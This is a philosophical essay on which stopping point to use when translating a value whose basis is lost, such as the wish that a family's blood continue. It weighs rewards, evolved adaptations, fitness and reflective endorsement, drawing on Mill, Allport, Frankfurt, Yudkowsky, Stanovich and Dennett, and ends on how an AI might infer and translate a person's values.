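Dearnaley imagines an AI asking what to do about adaptations that no longer suit our surroundings, such as the love of sugar and fat. It could respect our current values and let us eat ourselves to death. It could serve the values we would have if we had evolved to fit our present surroundings perfectly, or some compromise between the two. Or it could develop better appetite-reducing drugs to remove the problem.

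Serving perfectly adapted values sounds attractive only because of the example used. For people who can buy reliable contraceptives, better-adapted values might include disgust at the pill and an intense wish for a large family. Men with such values would be eager to donate sperm. Dearnaley notes that these values would still not be fitness itself, only the best approximation of it that a human brain could hold. But anyone who adopted them would behave much as the regress argument recommends.

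People worry about sugar and not about the contraceptive pill because they want to be healthy. Their worry isn't about having fewer children, since diabetes often develops after they have had their last child. So calling a value maladaptive doesn't identify what, if anything, is wrong with it. To judge that, a person has to compare it with the other things they care about.

That is more or less what Dearnaley recommends. He says that evolutionary psychology doesn't settle the question, and looks at what societies do. When little is at stake, they let people do what they like. When the stakes are higher, they use warning labels and social pressure, which most people welcome because they like sugar but don't want to die. For values that are seriously maladaptive and have no easy fix, he wants the AI to discuss with people what they would say if they knew more and had thought further. When a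 commenter pointed out that this continues Yudkowsky's proposal more than it replaces it, he largely agreed.

Dearnaley does once seem to treat fitness as a reason. He argues that it is maladaptive for people to give moral weight to AIs they have built, and that this could lead to human extinction. A commenter replied that the suffering of a sentient being matters whatever evolution favours. Dearnaley explained that he was offering practical advice to people who don't want everyone to die, which is nearly everybody. On that explanation, his advice rests on people's desire to avoid extinction, and calling the behaviour "maladaptive" gives them no further reason to follow it.

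#### Tribalism

One commenter objected that inferring human values from evolutionary psychology would probably lead to tribalism, because our ancestors looked after their own group. The commenter argued that the belief that everyone counts arose late, is unusual, and seems obvious only to people in places like present-day California.

Dearnaley agreed about the ancestors. But he thinks that intelligent people who now live in a worldwide culture of eight billion, with nuclear weapons, should count the whole species as their tribe, along with their pets. He added that humans tend to assume a tribe has a hundred or two hundred members, and that this habit has been maladaptive for thousands of years. The commenter replied that technologically advanced tribes were destroying one another at that moment.

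Dearnaley is right that even people who care only about their own group have good reasons to avoid nuclear war, but those reasons don't show that outsiders matter. A powerful country could follow his advice by keeping the peace with other nuclear powers while treating a weak neighbour as badly as it liked. He also judges the evolved preference unsuitable and replaces it with a better one, so the adaptations themselves don't determine who counts. On his account, fairness and favouring one's own side are both adaptations, so he needs some further standard to prefer fairness when they conflict.

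### Motives that outlive their origins

All these proposals trace a value to something earlier in the person's life or in the history of the species. The main objection is that a person can come to want something for its own sake and keep wanting it after the original cause is gone.

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), observed this in the love of money. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and people want it for what it buys. But some people come to want money itself, and they may go on wanting more of it even as their desire for the things it buys fades. Mill says the same of power, fame and virtue. He thinks people first valued virtue because it brought pleasure and protected them from pain, and that those who now love it for itself are right to do so.

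Mill also believed that people desire nothing except happiness, so he had to say that money and virtue become *parts* of happiness for those who love them. G. E. Moore calls this a glaring contradiction in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Moore seems right, because by happiness Mill means pleasure and the absence of pain, and a miser's coins are neither. But the contradiction comes from Mill's theory that happiness is the only end, not from his description of the miser, which is accurate.

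The psychologist Gordon Allport turned the same observation into a general principle. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued against theories that explained every adult interest by a few instincts. William McDougall, for instance, had derived a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac, an old man's philanthropy and a mother's love from a single parental instinct. Allport thought that adult motives have a "historical, not functional" connection to the earlier motives they grew out of, and no longer depend on them, just as a tree no longer depends on its seed.

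Most of his examples come from ordinary life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker, and still craves the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. A young mother looks after a baby she didn't want because she is afraid of what the neighbours will say, and she comes to love him. Years later he is a criminal who takes her money, and the same neighbours criticise her for indulging him. She stands by him even though none of her original motives is left.

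Allport also cites experiments on animals. W. C. Olson painted an irritating liquid on rats' ears, which made them scratch. A month later their ears looked healthy under a microscope, but they still scratched more than other rats. In other experiments, hungry rats learned a habit to get food and often repeated it when they were full.

In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then gave them injections that made them feel ill after eating the pellets. Rats that had earned only 100 pellets now pressed the lever much less. Rats that had earned 500 went on pressing it, even though they had lost their taste for the pellets. They seem to have been pressing out of habit, without a purpose. The experiment shows that behaviour can outlast its cause, but not that the rats wanted anything new. The banker, by contrast, misses the sea and would arrange a holiday to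 get to it.

McDougall had raised a related objection. If practice turned means into ends, the most practised skills should be the strongest motives, but adults don't walk or get dressed for the love of it. Allport conceded the point and amended his principle to say that only unfinished skills or interests drive people. A child learning to walk therefore does it for its own sake, and scholars and craftsmen stay motivated because their work is never finished. The amendment accounts well for walking, but it is less informative about love, which Allport also counts as never complete, because almost anything a person still wants could count as unfinished.

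The everyday cases are convincing even if Allport's explanation of them is not. They also create a problem for Sotala's proposal, one he brings up himself. If parents praise a child for sharing toys, the child eventually wants to share without praise. Sotala thinks the praise has changed the child's reward function, so that generosity is now rewarding in itself. "Stop at reward" is then ambiguous. It could mean the rewards people are born with, which would exclude generosity, the love of the sea and most of what makes one adult different from another. Or it could mean the rewards people have now, but those already include the learned value, so there is nothing further back to trace it to. Sotala has since wondered whether people take on new basic values, but the case of the mother and her criminal son is hard to explain if they don't.

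Dearnaley could reply that the tendency to become attached to what people practise is an adaptation. He already allows conditional adaptations, such as a disposition to care more about social cohesion after growing up in a time of danger. The banker's love of the sea could then count as the product of a rule like "love what you worked at when you were young". But if the definition admits every value that people learn by using their evolved capacities, it no longer excludes anything, and it can't be used to decide where to stop.

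The objection has a limit, because a motive that has outlived its origin isn't necessarily worth keeping. Allport's list of such motives includes phobias, tics and cravings for alcohol, and Mill warns that wanting something out of habit is no reason to think it good. He approves of the love of money only until it does more harm than good to people's happiness. So a motive's independence from its source is a reason not to replace it with that source, but the person still has to decide whether they want to have the motive.

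### What each proposal leaves of the bloodline

Applied to the wish that the family's blood should continue, the proposals stop at different places and preserve different things.

| Where the tracing stops | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards (Sotala's account of concepts) | Whatever the person enjoyed about the family, including learned pleasures such as telling its stories | The difference between a line that continues and a belief that it does, unless the rewards depend on the world |
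| Basic needs (Sotala's later suggestion) | Love, security and a sense of being useful | The family in particular, since friends could meet the same needs |
| Mammalian systems (Sarma and Hay) | Tenderness towards children and distress at losing them | Ancestors, distant descendants and the idea of a line |
| Evolved adaptations (Dearnaley) | Attachment to relatives, together with fairness towards other people | Anything that came from custom or as a by-product, which may include the belief in blood |

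None of these views implies that a person should envy the sperm donor, and adoption can count as good on all of them, because people who adopt a child ordinarily come to love it. This is least certain on Dearnaley's version. If researchers found an evolved preference for children who resemble their parents, his definition would count it as a human value, and an adopted child might then rank below a biological one, though the adoptive parents would presumably not care about the finding.

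Most of these stopping places are close to attachment and mutual support, which are one link beyond belonging to the family in the chain of purposes. They offer a good replacement for a person who wanted a family mainly for love and company. But the man who enjoys genealogy because his grandfather praised him may care more about his ancestors' names than about anybody's company. In that case, affection would not replace what he values. He would do better to write the family's history, if on reflection he still wants to.

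## Stopping at what the person would endorse

The man who enjoys genealogy might learn why he enjoys it, think about his grandfather's praise for a month, and still want to write the family's history. Many people would say he then has his answer. They are relying on his *endorsement*, meaning that he accepts an end as his own after informed reflection. Under this stopping rule, a translation should stop at the deepest end in the chain that the person would endorse.

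The rule excludes fitness for almost everyone, because people can accept all the biology and still not want what selection favoured. It also leaves the decision to the person who has lost something, rather than basing it on a theory of brain function they may never have heard of.

### Wanting to have a desire

People have many desires they would rather be without. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the will and the concept of a person*, compares three addicts with similar cravings. One hates his craving and struggles against it, one is glad of it, and one takes the drug without caring which of his desires wins. Frankfurt calls the third a *wanton*. The other two have *second-order desires*, or desires about what to desire.

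A second-order desire can fall short of endorsement. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of his account, gives the example of a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for drugs so that she can understand it, but doesn't want the craving to make her take any. Frankfurt reserves the term *second-order volition* for wanting a desire to be the one that moves you to act, which is what the rule requires. Someone might be curious how it feels to want a hundred descendants, yet not accept having them as an aim.

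The willing addict didn't choose the chemical cause of his craving, but he endorses the craving. Similarly, a father can learn that natural selection produced his love for his daughter and be glad that he has it. But never objecting to that love isn't enough to count as endorsing it. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), the psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes the ability to criticise one's desires from the motive to do so. A person with the ability may go decades without examining a desire because nothing has prompted them to.

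### What the person has to know

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would choose box B, and Yudkowsky calls that choice Fred's *volition*. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a very powerful AI would act on everyone's volition to the extent that their wishes agreed, also taking into account the kind of people they wish they were.

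In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real reason is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at his plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the killing. The correction comes largely from an ideal Fred already holds, whereas in the box example it came from a fact.

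Someone tracing a value needs both kinds of correction. The person who mourned the family's blood should know how heredity works, which links in the chain are reasons and which are causes, and what serving each link would mean in practice. They should also hear the best case for fitness, because rejecting an aim without hearing the argument for it isn't an informed choice.

More information isn't always better, however. An honest customs officer may stay honest partly because he never pictures in detail what the bribes would buy. If a vivid film of those things corrupted him, we wouldn't conclude that he had wanted bribes all along. Under the rule, the person needs to know what the ends are and where they lead, but should be free to walk out of a presentation designed to sway them.

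Who does the reflecting also matters. Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person and their extrapolated volition *distance*. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the extrapolated conclusion once somebody explained it; at a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious; at a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people helping a friend should stay within what the friend would readily accept, because humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helpers should defer to the friend. For a value in someone's own life, then, the actual person should do the reflecting. An immensely wiser version of them might choose fitness for reasons nobody alive could follow, but the person can't use those reasons now.

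Economists have a related dispute about working out what people would prefer if they didn't make mistakes. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2023) examines the complaint that this assumes a rational agent hidden inside each person, which is psychologically implausible. Asking what someone would endorse on reflection needn't assume a hidden verdict, because people often make up their minds by thinking. Someone who has never considered whether an adopted child continues the family can form an opinion about it without already having one.

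### Why acceptance should settle anything

Street offers the strongest reason for giving endorsement this role. Her dilemma led her to reject realism, and she holds that values depend on the valuer's own standpoint, which is a form of *constructivism*. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, explains that for constructivists a thing is valuable if its value follows from the point of view of somebody who already values things. In Street's version, the starting point is whatever a particular person happens to value, and reason alone doesn't give everyone the same aims.

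If she is right, a father's endorsement is more than a clue to where he should stop. Copies of his genes matter only if something he already values, together with the facts, gives him a reason to care about them. He can still be mistaken, for instance if he has missed a fact.

Schwartz and Velasco ask whose point of view Street means. Street would presumably say that Ann has a reason to buy a calculator, but they argue that this doesn't follow from Ann's point of view or from that of agents in general. Agents in general may have no use for calculators. Ann's values might support the purchase if we add that she wants to pass an exam and can't pass without a calculator, but she may not know she needs one. The objection is another reason to build information into the rule, because Ann's wish to pass won't lead her to buy a calculator until someone tells her what is in the exam.

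Realists can use the rule too, but only as evidence of what is valuable. On their view, a person could reflect carefully and still endorse something worthless, just as a careful scientist can accept a false theory.

### The robot's rebellion

Stanovich (2004), in *The robot's rebellion*, contrasts the interests of genes with those of persons. He took the title from a passage in which Richard Dawkins describes humans as machines built by genes and says that we alone can rebel against them. These interests usually coincide, since a person has to stay alive to reproduce, but they can differ. A honeybee dies when it stings an intruder, but stinging may help spread the genes it shares with the hive. Prospect's *What drives the human*, a review of the book, gives contraception as another example.

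In a Point of Inquiry interview (*Keith Stanovich*, 2007), Stanovich describes the rebellion against our genes in stages. Selection optimises for genes, so people who use logic and decision theory to get what they want are already rebelling. They can then judge the wants themselves. What spreads copies of a gene differs from what matters to a person, even though genes don't literally have interests.

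Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, observe that mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed methods for evolutionarily new problems, such as producing scientific knowledge or understanding markets. They argue that nothing justifies measuring human rationality by these methods, because those are the wrong goals from an evolutionary perspective. Their argument may be reasonable for someone studying how well a mental mechanism does the job it evolved for. But a woman who wants to understand markets needs economics, whatever her brain evolved to do.

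Another weakness of Stanovich's contrast is that it doesn't identify the person's own interests. He holds that ideas, like genes, can spread even when they harm people, although he thinks most ideas spread because they are useful. A person who set aside every aim she got from her genes or her culture would have hardly any left. The capacity to reflect also has an evolutionary history. In *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, Over and Evans (2001) describe Stanovich and his colleague Richard West as holding that deliberate thinking mainly serves normative rather than evolutionary rationality. If selection built deliberate thinking, a critic can say that the robot's rebellion is itself part of its programming.

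### Dennett's sleeping traveller

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this worry in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to spend the intervening years in a refrigerated capsule. To protect the capsule, the traveller builds a robot that can find energy and move away from danger. The traveller can't foresee four hundred years of trouble, so the robot has to make its own plans and form new aims. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon the capsule. Dennett thinks most of us would still say that the first robot's purposes derive from the traveller's.

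Our bodies have protected genes in much the same way. Dennett argues that if the robot's purposes are only derived, then ours are too, and they derive from natural selection. He was attacking the idea that human thoughts have a meaning they don't get from anything else, and he wasn't telling anyone to serve their genes. But a defender of the regress can use his argument to answer the usual objection, which is that the chain passes from a person's reasons to their causes. If those reasons derive from selection, perhaps what selection favors takes priority over them.

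The natural reply is that a purpose can come from a process without the process keeping authority over it. Someone who sends a parcel by courier clearly does keep authority, and if she changes her mind, the courier should turn back. But her authority comes from his agreement to carry the parcel for her. Suppose, by contrast, that two shopkeepers have a daughter so that someone will take over the shop, and bring her up to be good with money. Her existence and talents come from their plan, but she is still free to become a vet, even though her parents, unlike natural selection, have hopes that she can disappoint.

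The robot is a harder case, because abandoning the capsule would kill the traveller. A robot able to understand this would have a strong reason to stay. But a stranger who came across the capsule would also have a reason to protect it, even though the traveller didn't build the stranger. The reason comes from what would happen to the traveller. Nobody has made a promise to natural selection, and nothing comparable happens to it if people have fewer children.

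Dennett's defender might say that the source of a purpose still determines what that purpose is, just as a courier would ask the sender about an illegible address. But Papineau's account suggests that selection itself gave people desires for things that come well before fitness in the regress. So the reply to Dennett holds up, and although people may have their purposes because of selection, that doesn't oblige them to pursue fitness.

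### People who seem to accept fitness

A few people say they do want what selection favours. *A Darwinian Response to Sam Harris's Moral Landscape Challenge*, posted on LessWrong by a writer for a Swedish blog, defends a theory called ethical fitnessism. In the discussion, the writer claimed to approve of whatever raised their own fitness, even if it made their life less pleasant, and to care nothing for other ethical principles that conflicted with this.

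A sceptical reader asked whether a man ought to commit a rape that would produce a child if he could get away with it, whether a childless woman should get pregnant if she has a 50 per cent chance of dying, and whether an infertile person should care what they do at all. The fitnessist replied that the theory concerns how long the genes behind one's behaviour survive, not having as many children as possible. On this view, since all humans share such genes, everyone has an interest in preventing violence, the woman can help her relatives, and the infertile person has the whole species to care for.

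That is far from inclusive fitness. In Hamilton's rule, the relatedness of two strangers is close to zero even though nearly all their DNA is identical, so helping a stranger does nothing to spread one's own variants at the expense of others. The reader also pointed out that humans share genes with pomegranates, and asked how many pomegranates were worth a human life. The fitnessist thought that growing them would be short-sighted, and spoke of preserving the whole body of organic life. This sounds like the fairly common wish for life to continue.

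Two imaginary cases can help separate the goal of copying one's genes from more immediate goals. Suppose a laboratory put someone's distinctive genes into bacteria. A bacterium that divides every twenty minutes has about a billion descendants after ten hours. This should delight anyone who wanted copies for their own sake, but someone who wanted children or a future for humanity would not care. Now suppose a sperm donor learns that his clinic mixed up the samples and all "his" children are another man's. He can still be pleased for the couples if he wanted to help childless people have children, but if he wanted descendants, he did not get them.

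Prolific donors usually claim motives closer to the first. The lawyer for the man whom the court in The Hague banned said his client wanted to help people who couldn't otherwise conceive. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, wrote in 2024 that he had more than a hundred biological children through donation. He said a clinic had described donating as a civic duty, and that he hoped to publish his DNA so the children could find one another. These statements may flatter the donors, and a man can want both to be generous and to have descendants. But a man who only wanted to spread his genes wouldn't make it a priority to help the children find one another.

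Some pronatalists, who campaign for higher birth rates, do count their descendants. Business Insider reported in 2022 on Malcolm and Simone Collins, an American couple who calculated that if they and each of their descendants had eight children for eleven generations, their descendants would outnumber everyone now alive. The arithmetic is right, since $8^{11}$ is about 8.6 billion. But if no descendants married each other, each person in the last generation would carry on average only one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048, of either founder's DNA, for a total of $4^{11}$, or about 4.2 million, copies of each founder's genome. The couple have also put great effort into designing a family culture to hand down, with its own holidays. This makes good sense if they want their way of life to survive, but it would help copy their DNA only by persuading the next generation to have eight children.

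Someone might still accept the bacteria. If he has heard that selection has no authority over him, has seen that "fitness" covers several different counts, and still wants copies of his genes, the endorsement rule stops at fitness for him. Rejecting his answer just because it is unwelcome would mean abandoning the rule. But his answer gives nobody else a reason to want copies, and it doesn't excuse what he does to get them. The Dutch court found that the donor had misled parents about how many children he already had.

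The Swedish writer's case is less clear, because part of the argument for fitnessism was that, by definition, selection makes organisms tend to act on it. Another reader objected that this only labels whatever selection favours. If the writer accepts fitnessism because of that argument, they might no longer accept it after learning what is wrong with the argument.

### Whether reflection can be trusted

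Street's worry about testing some evolved values against others applies to this rule too. A person could reach a verdict because of evolved feelings and use reasoning only to defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses such rationalisation as a challenge to the view that moral reflection is autonomous.

There is experimental evidence that people will defend views they don't hold. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people in Sweden to rate statements about moral questions, then secretly reversed two of the statements on the form. When the participants read out and explained their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own, and many gave sensible arguments for it. People may also endorse a desire because approving of it sounds good. A commenter on the post *Stanovich on CEV* asks how to tell someone who would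 prefer not to want cigarettes from someone who merely thinks it is good to believe that smoking is bad.

These findings cast more doubt on quick endorsements than on slow ones. One conversation is not enough reason to redirect a lifelong wish. But if a woman gives the same answer in March and in November, both to a friend who agrees with her and to one who doesn't, and spends her weekends acting on it, on-the-spot rationalisation is a poor explanation for her answer.

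Constructivism doesn't remove the difficulty. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose this person would drop the belief after reflecting with full information, including certain facts about evolution. On a constructivist view, those facts then count against the belief, even though no independent moral truth is involved. Dale and Saad add that selection may also have influenced belief in constructivism itself. Their first point seems to describe the rule working as it should, since the person decides what an origin means for a value. The second is a reason not to be too sure of Street's defence of the rule.

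#### The order of the arguments

The person who mourned the family's bloodline might first spend time with a couple and their adopted son, and come to think that upbringing makes a family. A cousin found later through a DNA test would then seem like a pleasant stranger. If the person had met the cousin first and heard the grandmother's laugh, they might have decided that descent was what mattered and that adoption was second best.

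Philosophers are susceptible to this too. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral puzzles affected which general principles they accepted afterwards. Stanovich thinks that struggling to bring desires into line can itself make them less stable and more sensitive to context. Dale and Saad raise a similar problem for AI systems, which might respond acceptably to any single debunking argument but still go wrong after a series of them, especially if they could choose which ones to look for. The same could happen to people, who also choose what they read.

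One precaution is to go through the considerations again later, in a different order. An answer that stays the same deserves some confidence, but if it changes, the person hasn't yet endorsed either answer. Yudkowsky calls it *spread* when an extrapolation could come out in several ways, and thinks an AI facing too much spread should stop and ask instead of guessing. A person can also wait, unless the decision has a deadline, as a decision about having children does.

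#### Different people and cruel ends

Two sisters who both believed in hereditary blood could stop at different links, one at descent and the other at belonging. They wouldn't be contradicting each other, any more than if they liked different music. The difference becomes a problem when they have to act together, such as when deciding whether an adopted nephew should inherit the farm. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, settled wish in 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one in 60 per cent. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and the sisters can't get them from their private reflections.

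Cruelty is a more serious problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. He has no conflicting values and is missing no fact that would change his mind, so he would endorse torture. Street accepts that such a creature would have reason to torture people, but stresses that he would be very unlike any actual human. The Toledo official who wanted to keep certain families out of office is a more realistic test. He probably also values fairness or the good of the city, and if he learns that the families are like any others, he may find that excluding them conflicts with those values.

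Some people hear all the facts and stay cruel. The rule then correctly identifies what they want, but it doesn't determine what other people should put up with. The excluded families have their own ends and good reason to resist the man who excludes them. Anyone who wants the rule to guarantee decent results has to add a moral limit to it.

### Repairing the boat at sea

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared our knowledge to a boat that sailors have to rebuild at sea. They can't bring it ashore, so they stand on some planks while they replace others. Stanovich applies the comparison to desires. In the 2007 interview, the host asked who the robot was if there was no self behind its genes and ideas. Stanovich answered that there is no firm ground, and that people can use the desires they think are good to evaluate the rest, then evaluate those good desires in the same way.

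The comparison also deals with a second regress, which runs upwards. In the pages that *Stanovich on CEV* quotes, a smoker called John wishes he didn't want to smoke. He can then ask whether he stands by that wish, and he may find that he cares more about smoking. Stanovich suspects that most people can manage at most about three levels above the original desire. He sees no reason to privilege any level, though philosophers have tended to treat the highest as the true self. A boy raised in a strict sect may have a high-level wish never to question its elders, but being high-level doesn't make that wish more his own than his curiosity is.

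So revision from within aims at agreement among a person's values. The mourner might first rely on love for their children to ask whether blood should matter. Later they could rely on a sense of fairness to ask whether they love their children too unequally. They examine each value in turn, and none of these values has to come from outside evolution.

The comparison doesn't guarantee that the work will succeed. Stanovich admits that the sailors may stand on a rotten plank and lose the boat. A prejudice that runs through someone's feelings, friendships and reading could pass every check, since each part of it would support the others. Two people who start by trusting different values may also end up with different sets of values, each sound by its holder's standards. Scientists also rely on some beliefs while testing others, but a failed experiment can surprise them. People are surprised in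 this way less often about their values, though they may live by an end for a few years and find it empty.

### Choosing an end or vetoing it

The word "deepest" in the rule causes a problem that better reflection wouldn't remove. The person who mourned the family's blood would probably endorse three links of the chain: wanting their children to belong to the family, wanting the family to love one another, and wanting the children to live. They would reject only the copying of genes, so the deepest end they endorse is surviving offspring. But children can survive in another family that never mentions their ancestors. The rule therefore avoids fitness but still goes too far, because a translation that stops at survival loses everything that was special about the wish.

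A person can accept an end without accepting it as a replacement for what they lost. A widow can want her garden to flourish without regarding it as a substitute for her husband. So the person should ask of each link in the chain, "Would I accept this in place of what I lost?" Most would say no to surviving offspring, and might say yes to belonging or descent. If they say no to every link, there is nothing to translate, and they can grieve.

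Asked in that form, the question sometimes identifies a single end. For example, a person may consider the adopted child and the unknown biological child and be sure that only the adopted one continues the family. Often, though, people find several replacements acceptable and have no settled ranking. They also need somebody to list the candidates before they can judge them. In those cases, endorsement can only rule candidates out, and another rule is needed to decide which to propose first. The nearest end that still exists is a good first proposal because it keeps the most of the original wish. If the person rejects it, they can consider the next nearest.

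Yudkowsky gives a reason for trusting a "no" more readily than a "yes". He thinks an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now but a good reason to stop anyone destroying it. Preventing something usually takes less certainty than steering everybody towards one particular result. The asymmetry has exceptions in a single life, because a woman who decides at forty not to have children may not be able to reverse that. But it holds for most translations, and it applies directly to the last link in the chain, the step to evolutionary fitness. A guess that a wiser self might one day embrace fitness is too weak to make it anyone's aim, but a clear refusal from the present person is enough to rule it out.

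## Carrying out a translation, and what changes when an AI does it

Someone who has lost a value and heard all the arguments about where to stop still has to decide what to do. Suppose a man who mourned his family's blood can adopt an unrelated child and raise it, have one genetic child and raise it, or donate sperm and father 50 children he will never meet.

### Scoring three ways to continue a family

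Fitness is the easiest standard to score. We can count the children and weight each by relatedness, which is 1/2 for a parent and a genetic child. Adoption then scores 0, raising one genetic child scores 0.5, and a donation that produces 50 children scores 50 × 0.5 = 25. Adopting a sister's orphaned daughter would score 0.25 if she would otherwise have died, because a man's relatedness to his niece is 1/4.

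We can also count the nearest end that still exists. If he stops at belonging, he counts the children who belong to the family, which gives one for each of the first two options and none for donation. If he stops at descent, he checks whether the line continues. It does under every option except adoption, though donation produces 49 more children than that requires.

The remaining rules have no natural unit, so their scores in the table, from 0 to 10, are invented. The last two rows describe two brothers who have reflected on the same facts and endorse different goals. Martin thinks upbringing makes a family, and would rather give a home to a child who needs one. Paul wants descendants, and would like to know them.

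| Stopping rule | Adopt and raise a child | Raise one genetic child | Father 50 donor children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness (offspring weighted by relatedness) | 0 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Nearest end: belonging (children who belong) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearest end: descent (1 if the line continues) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards (invented) | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Needs for love, security and usefulness (invented) | 8 | 8 | 1 |
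| Evolved motives (invented) | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Martin's endorsement (invented) | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Paul's endorsement (invented) | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The scores for rewards include some pleasure the donor gets from thinking about his 50 children, which he would feel even if the clinic had mixed up the samples. The scores for evolved motives are based on the assumption that people have a slight inborn preference for children who resemble them. Without that assumption, adoption and raising a genetic child would get the same score for evolved motives.

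Fitness is the only rule that ranks donation first without a tie. The invented scores could be off by a few points without changing this, because donation trails adoption by at least five points on rewards, needs and evolved motives. Adoption's rank varies much more from rule to rule. It comes first or ties for first on belonging, rewards, needs and Martin's endorsement, but last on fitness, descent and Paul's endorsement, while raising one genetic child never comes last.

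These three options rank in the same order on belonging and on needs, but a fourth would rank differently on each. If the man moved in with some old friends, he might score 8 on needs but would score 0 on belonging.

### Why averaging the scores doesn't help

Someone unsure which rule is right might want to combine the rules. Dale and Saad describe two general ways of acting under moral uncertainty. One, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever view you find most credible. The other is to weight each view by your confidence in it and choose the option with the highest expected value.

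Suppose the man is 96 per cent confident in belonging and 4 per cent confident in fitness. Under My Favourite Theory, he should follow belonging. If he instead weights the raw scores by his confidence in each theory, adoption gets 0.96 × 1 = 0.96, raising a genetic child gets 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98, and donation gets 0.04 × 25 = 1.00. He should then become a sperm donor, even though he thinks the theory favouring it is very probably false.

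The calculation mistakenly treats one child who belongs as worth the same as two genetic children, an exchange rate that neither rule supports. Dale and Saad mention comparing values across theories as a known difficulty for the expected-value approach. Dividing each row by its highest score would stop fitness from dominating, but then the value of a genetic child on the fitness row would depend on how many donor children happened to be on the list. It would be 0.02 with 50 donor children and 0.002 with 500.

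### When the ancestors are gone

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on AI alignment, asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts. Readers who discussed the essay imagined a person who justifies nearly everything by the happiness of their ancestors' spirits, which makes it harder to answer that the AI needn't do anything.

A hypothetical shopkeeper brought up this way gives honest weight and works hard because he believes the spirits are watching. He burns incense for them on the anniversaries of their deaths. He refuses to speak to a cousin because she married into a family that once cheated his great-grandfather. Then he stops believing in spirits. The discussion listed four responses a real person might be tempted to make.

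He could give up every value that depended on the spirits, which would treat all his values as means to pleasing them. That may be right for the incense, if he burned it only because the spirits enjoyed the smell. It is probably wrong for honesty, because his customers lose money when he cheats them, and he can care about that whether or not his grandfather is watching.

He could keep all the same values without the spirits. This would let him keep his honesty and carry on with his life while he thinks. But he would also keep the feud, which only habit now supports.

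He could keep the values and make the ancestors' happiness more abstract by trying to live as his ancestors would have wished. This is close to stopping at the nearest surviving end, because his ancestors did live and have wishes, and people often keep promises to the dead without believing that the dead will know. But his great-grandfather would have wished the feud to continue. His ancestors, up to 1,024 of them in the tenth generation back alone, also disagreed with one another.

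He could keep most of his values and change those that ancestor worship had distorted. To do that, he has to tell a distorted value from one that the spirits merely gave him a pleasant reason to hold, and he can do so only by using his other values. For example, if he thinks people shouldn't suffer for what their in-laws' grandparents did, he has a reason to call his cousin.

The last response seems best as a general policy, but he doesn't have to choose one response for everything. He can stay honest for his customers' sake, visit the graves out of gratitude, end the feud, and keep burning incense only if he likes it.

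He may also distrust his first reaction to losing his faith. In the week afterwards he might feel that nothing matters, and he would be right not to treat that feeling as a discovery about his values. A friend who wanted to help would wait, rather than just predict what he was about to do and help him do it.

### Signs of a wrong stop

A translation has probably gone too far if it makes a person's separate values interchangeable. The shopkeeper could trace both his honesty and his feud with his cousin to cooperation among relatives, if worshipping the same ancestors once helped a family stick together. One step further, both serve to spread copies of genes, and he could make up for cheating a customer by snubbing his cousin more. To check for this, he can translate two of his values and ask whether he would accept more of one in exchange for less of the other. If he would, as he might with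 two brands of incense, merging them does no harm.

Another sign of going too far is that the holder rejects the result. Paul might accept that his wish for descendants has something to do with feeling secure, and still be insulted by the offer of a pension. Rejection is a less reliable sign soon after a loss, when people tend to reject everything. A widower who can't bear the thought of new friends in March may be glad of them by Christmas. A refusal is stronger evidence if it lasts, and if the person can name what the offered end leaves out.

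Stopping too early shows up differently, in a new object that serves none of the purposes the old one did. Suppose the man who mourned his family's blood learns that DNA carries heredity, and pays a company to freeze a sample of his own. The sample will last a very long time, as he wanted the blood to. But it doesn't make anyone a member of the family, continue the line, or bring anyone affection. The shopkeeper would make a similar mistake if he bought a machine that burned incense on the right dates.

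We have to judge this by what the old object did in the person's life, not only by what they would have said about it. If asked what the blood was for, they might answer "to last", and the freezer satisfies that answer. But they can also ask what would have been bad about the blood dying out. If they imagine an empty house and nobody to remember their parents, the freezer doesn't help.

Neither sign detects a bad value. A translation of the feud could avoid both mistakes and still leave the cousin alone at New Year.

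### What an AI would have to find out

An AI translating a person's value for them has to work from evidence, since it can't consult itself as the person could. *The Pointers Problem* begins with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news, but the person doesn't see it in the pictures, so they rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few pictures do show mass graves and the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may learn only that they prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

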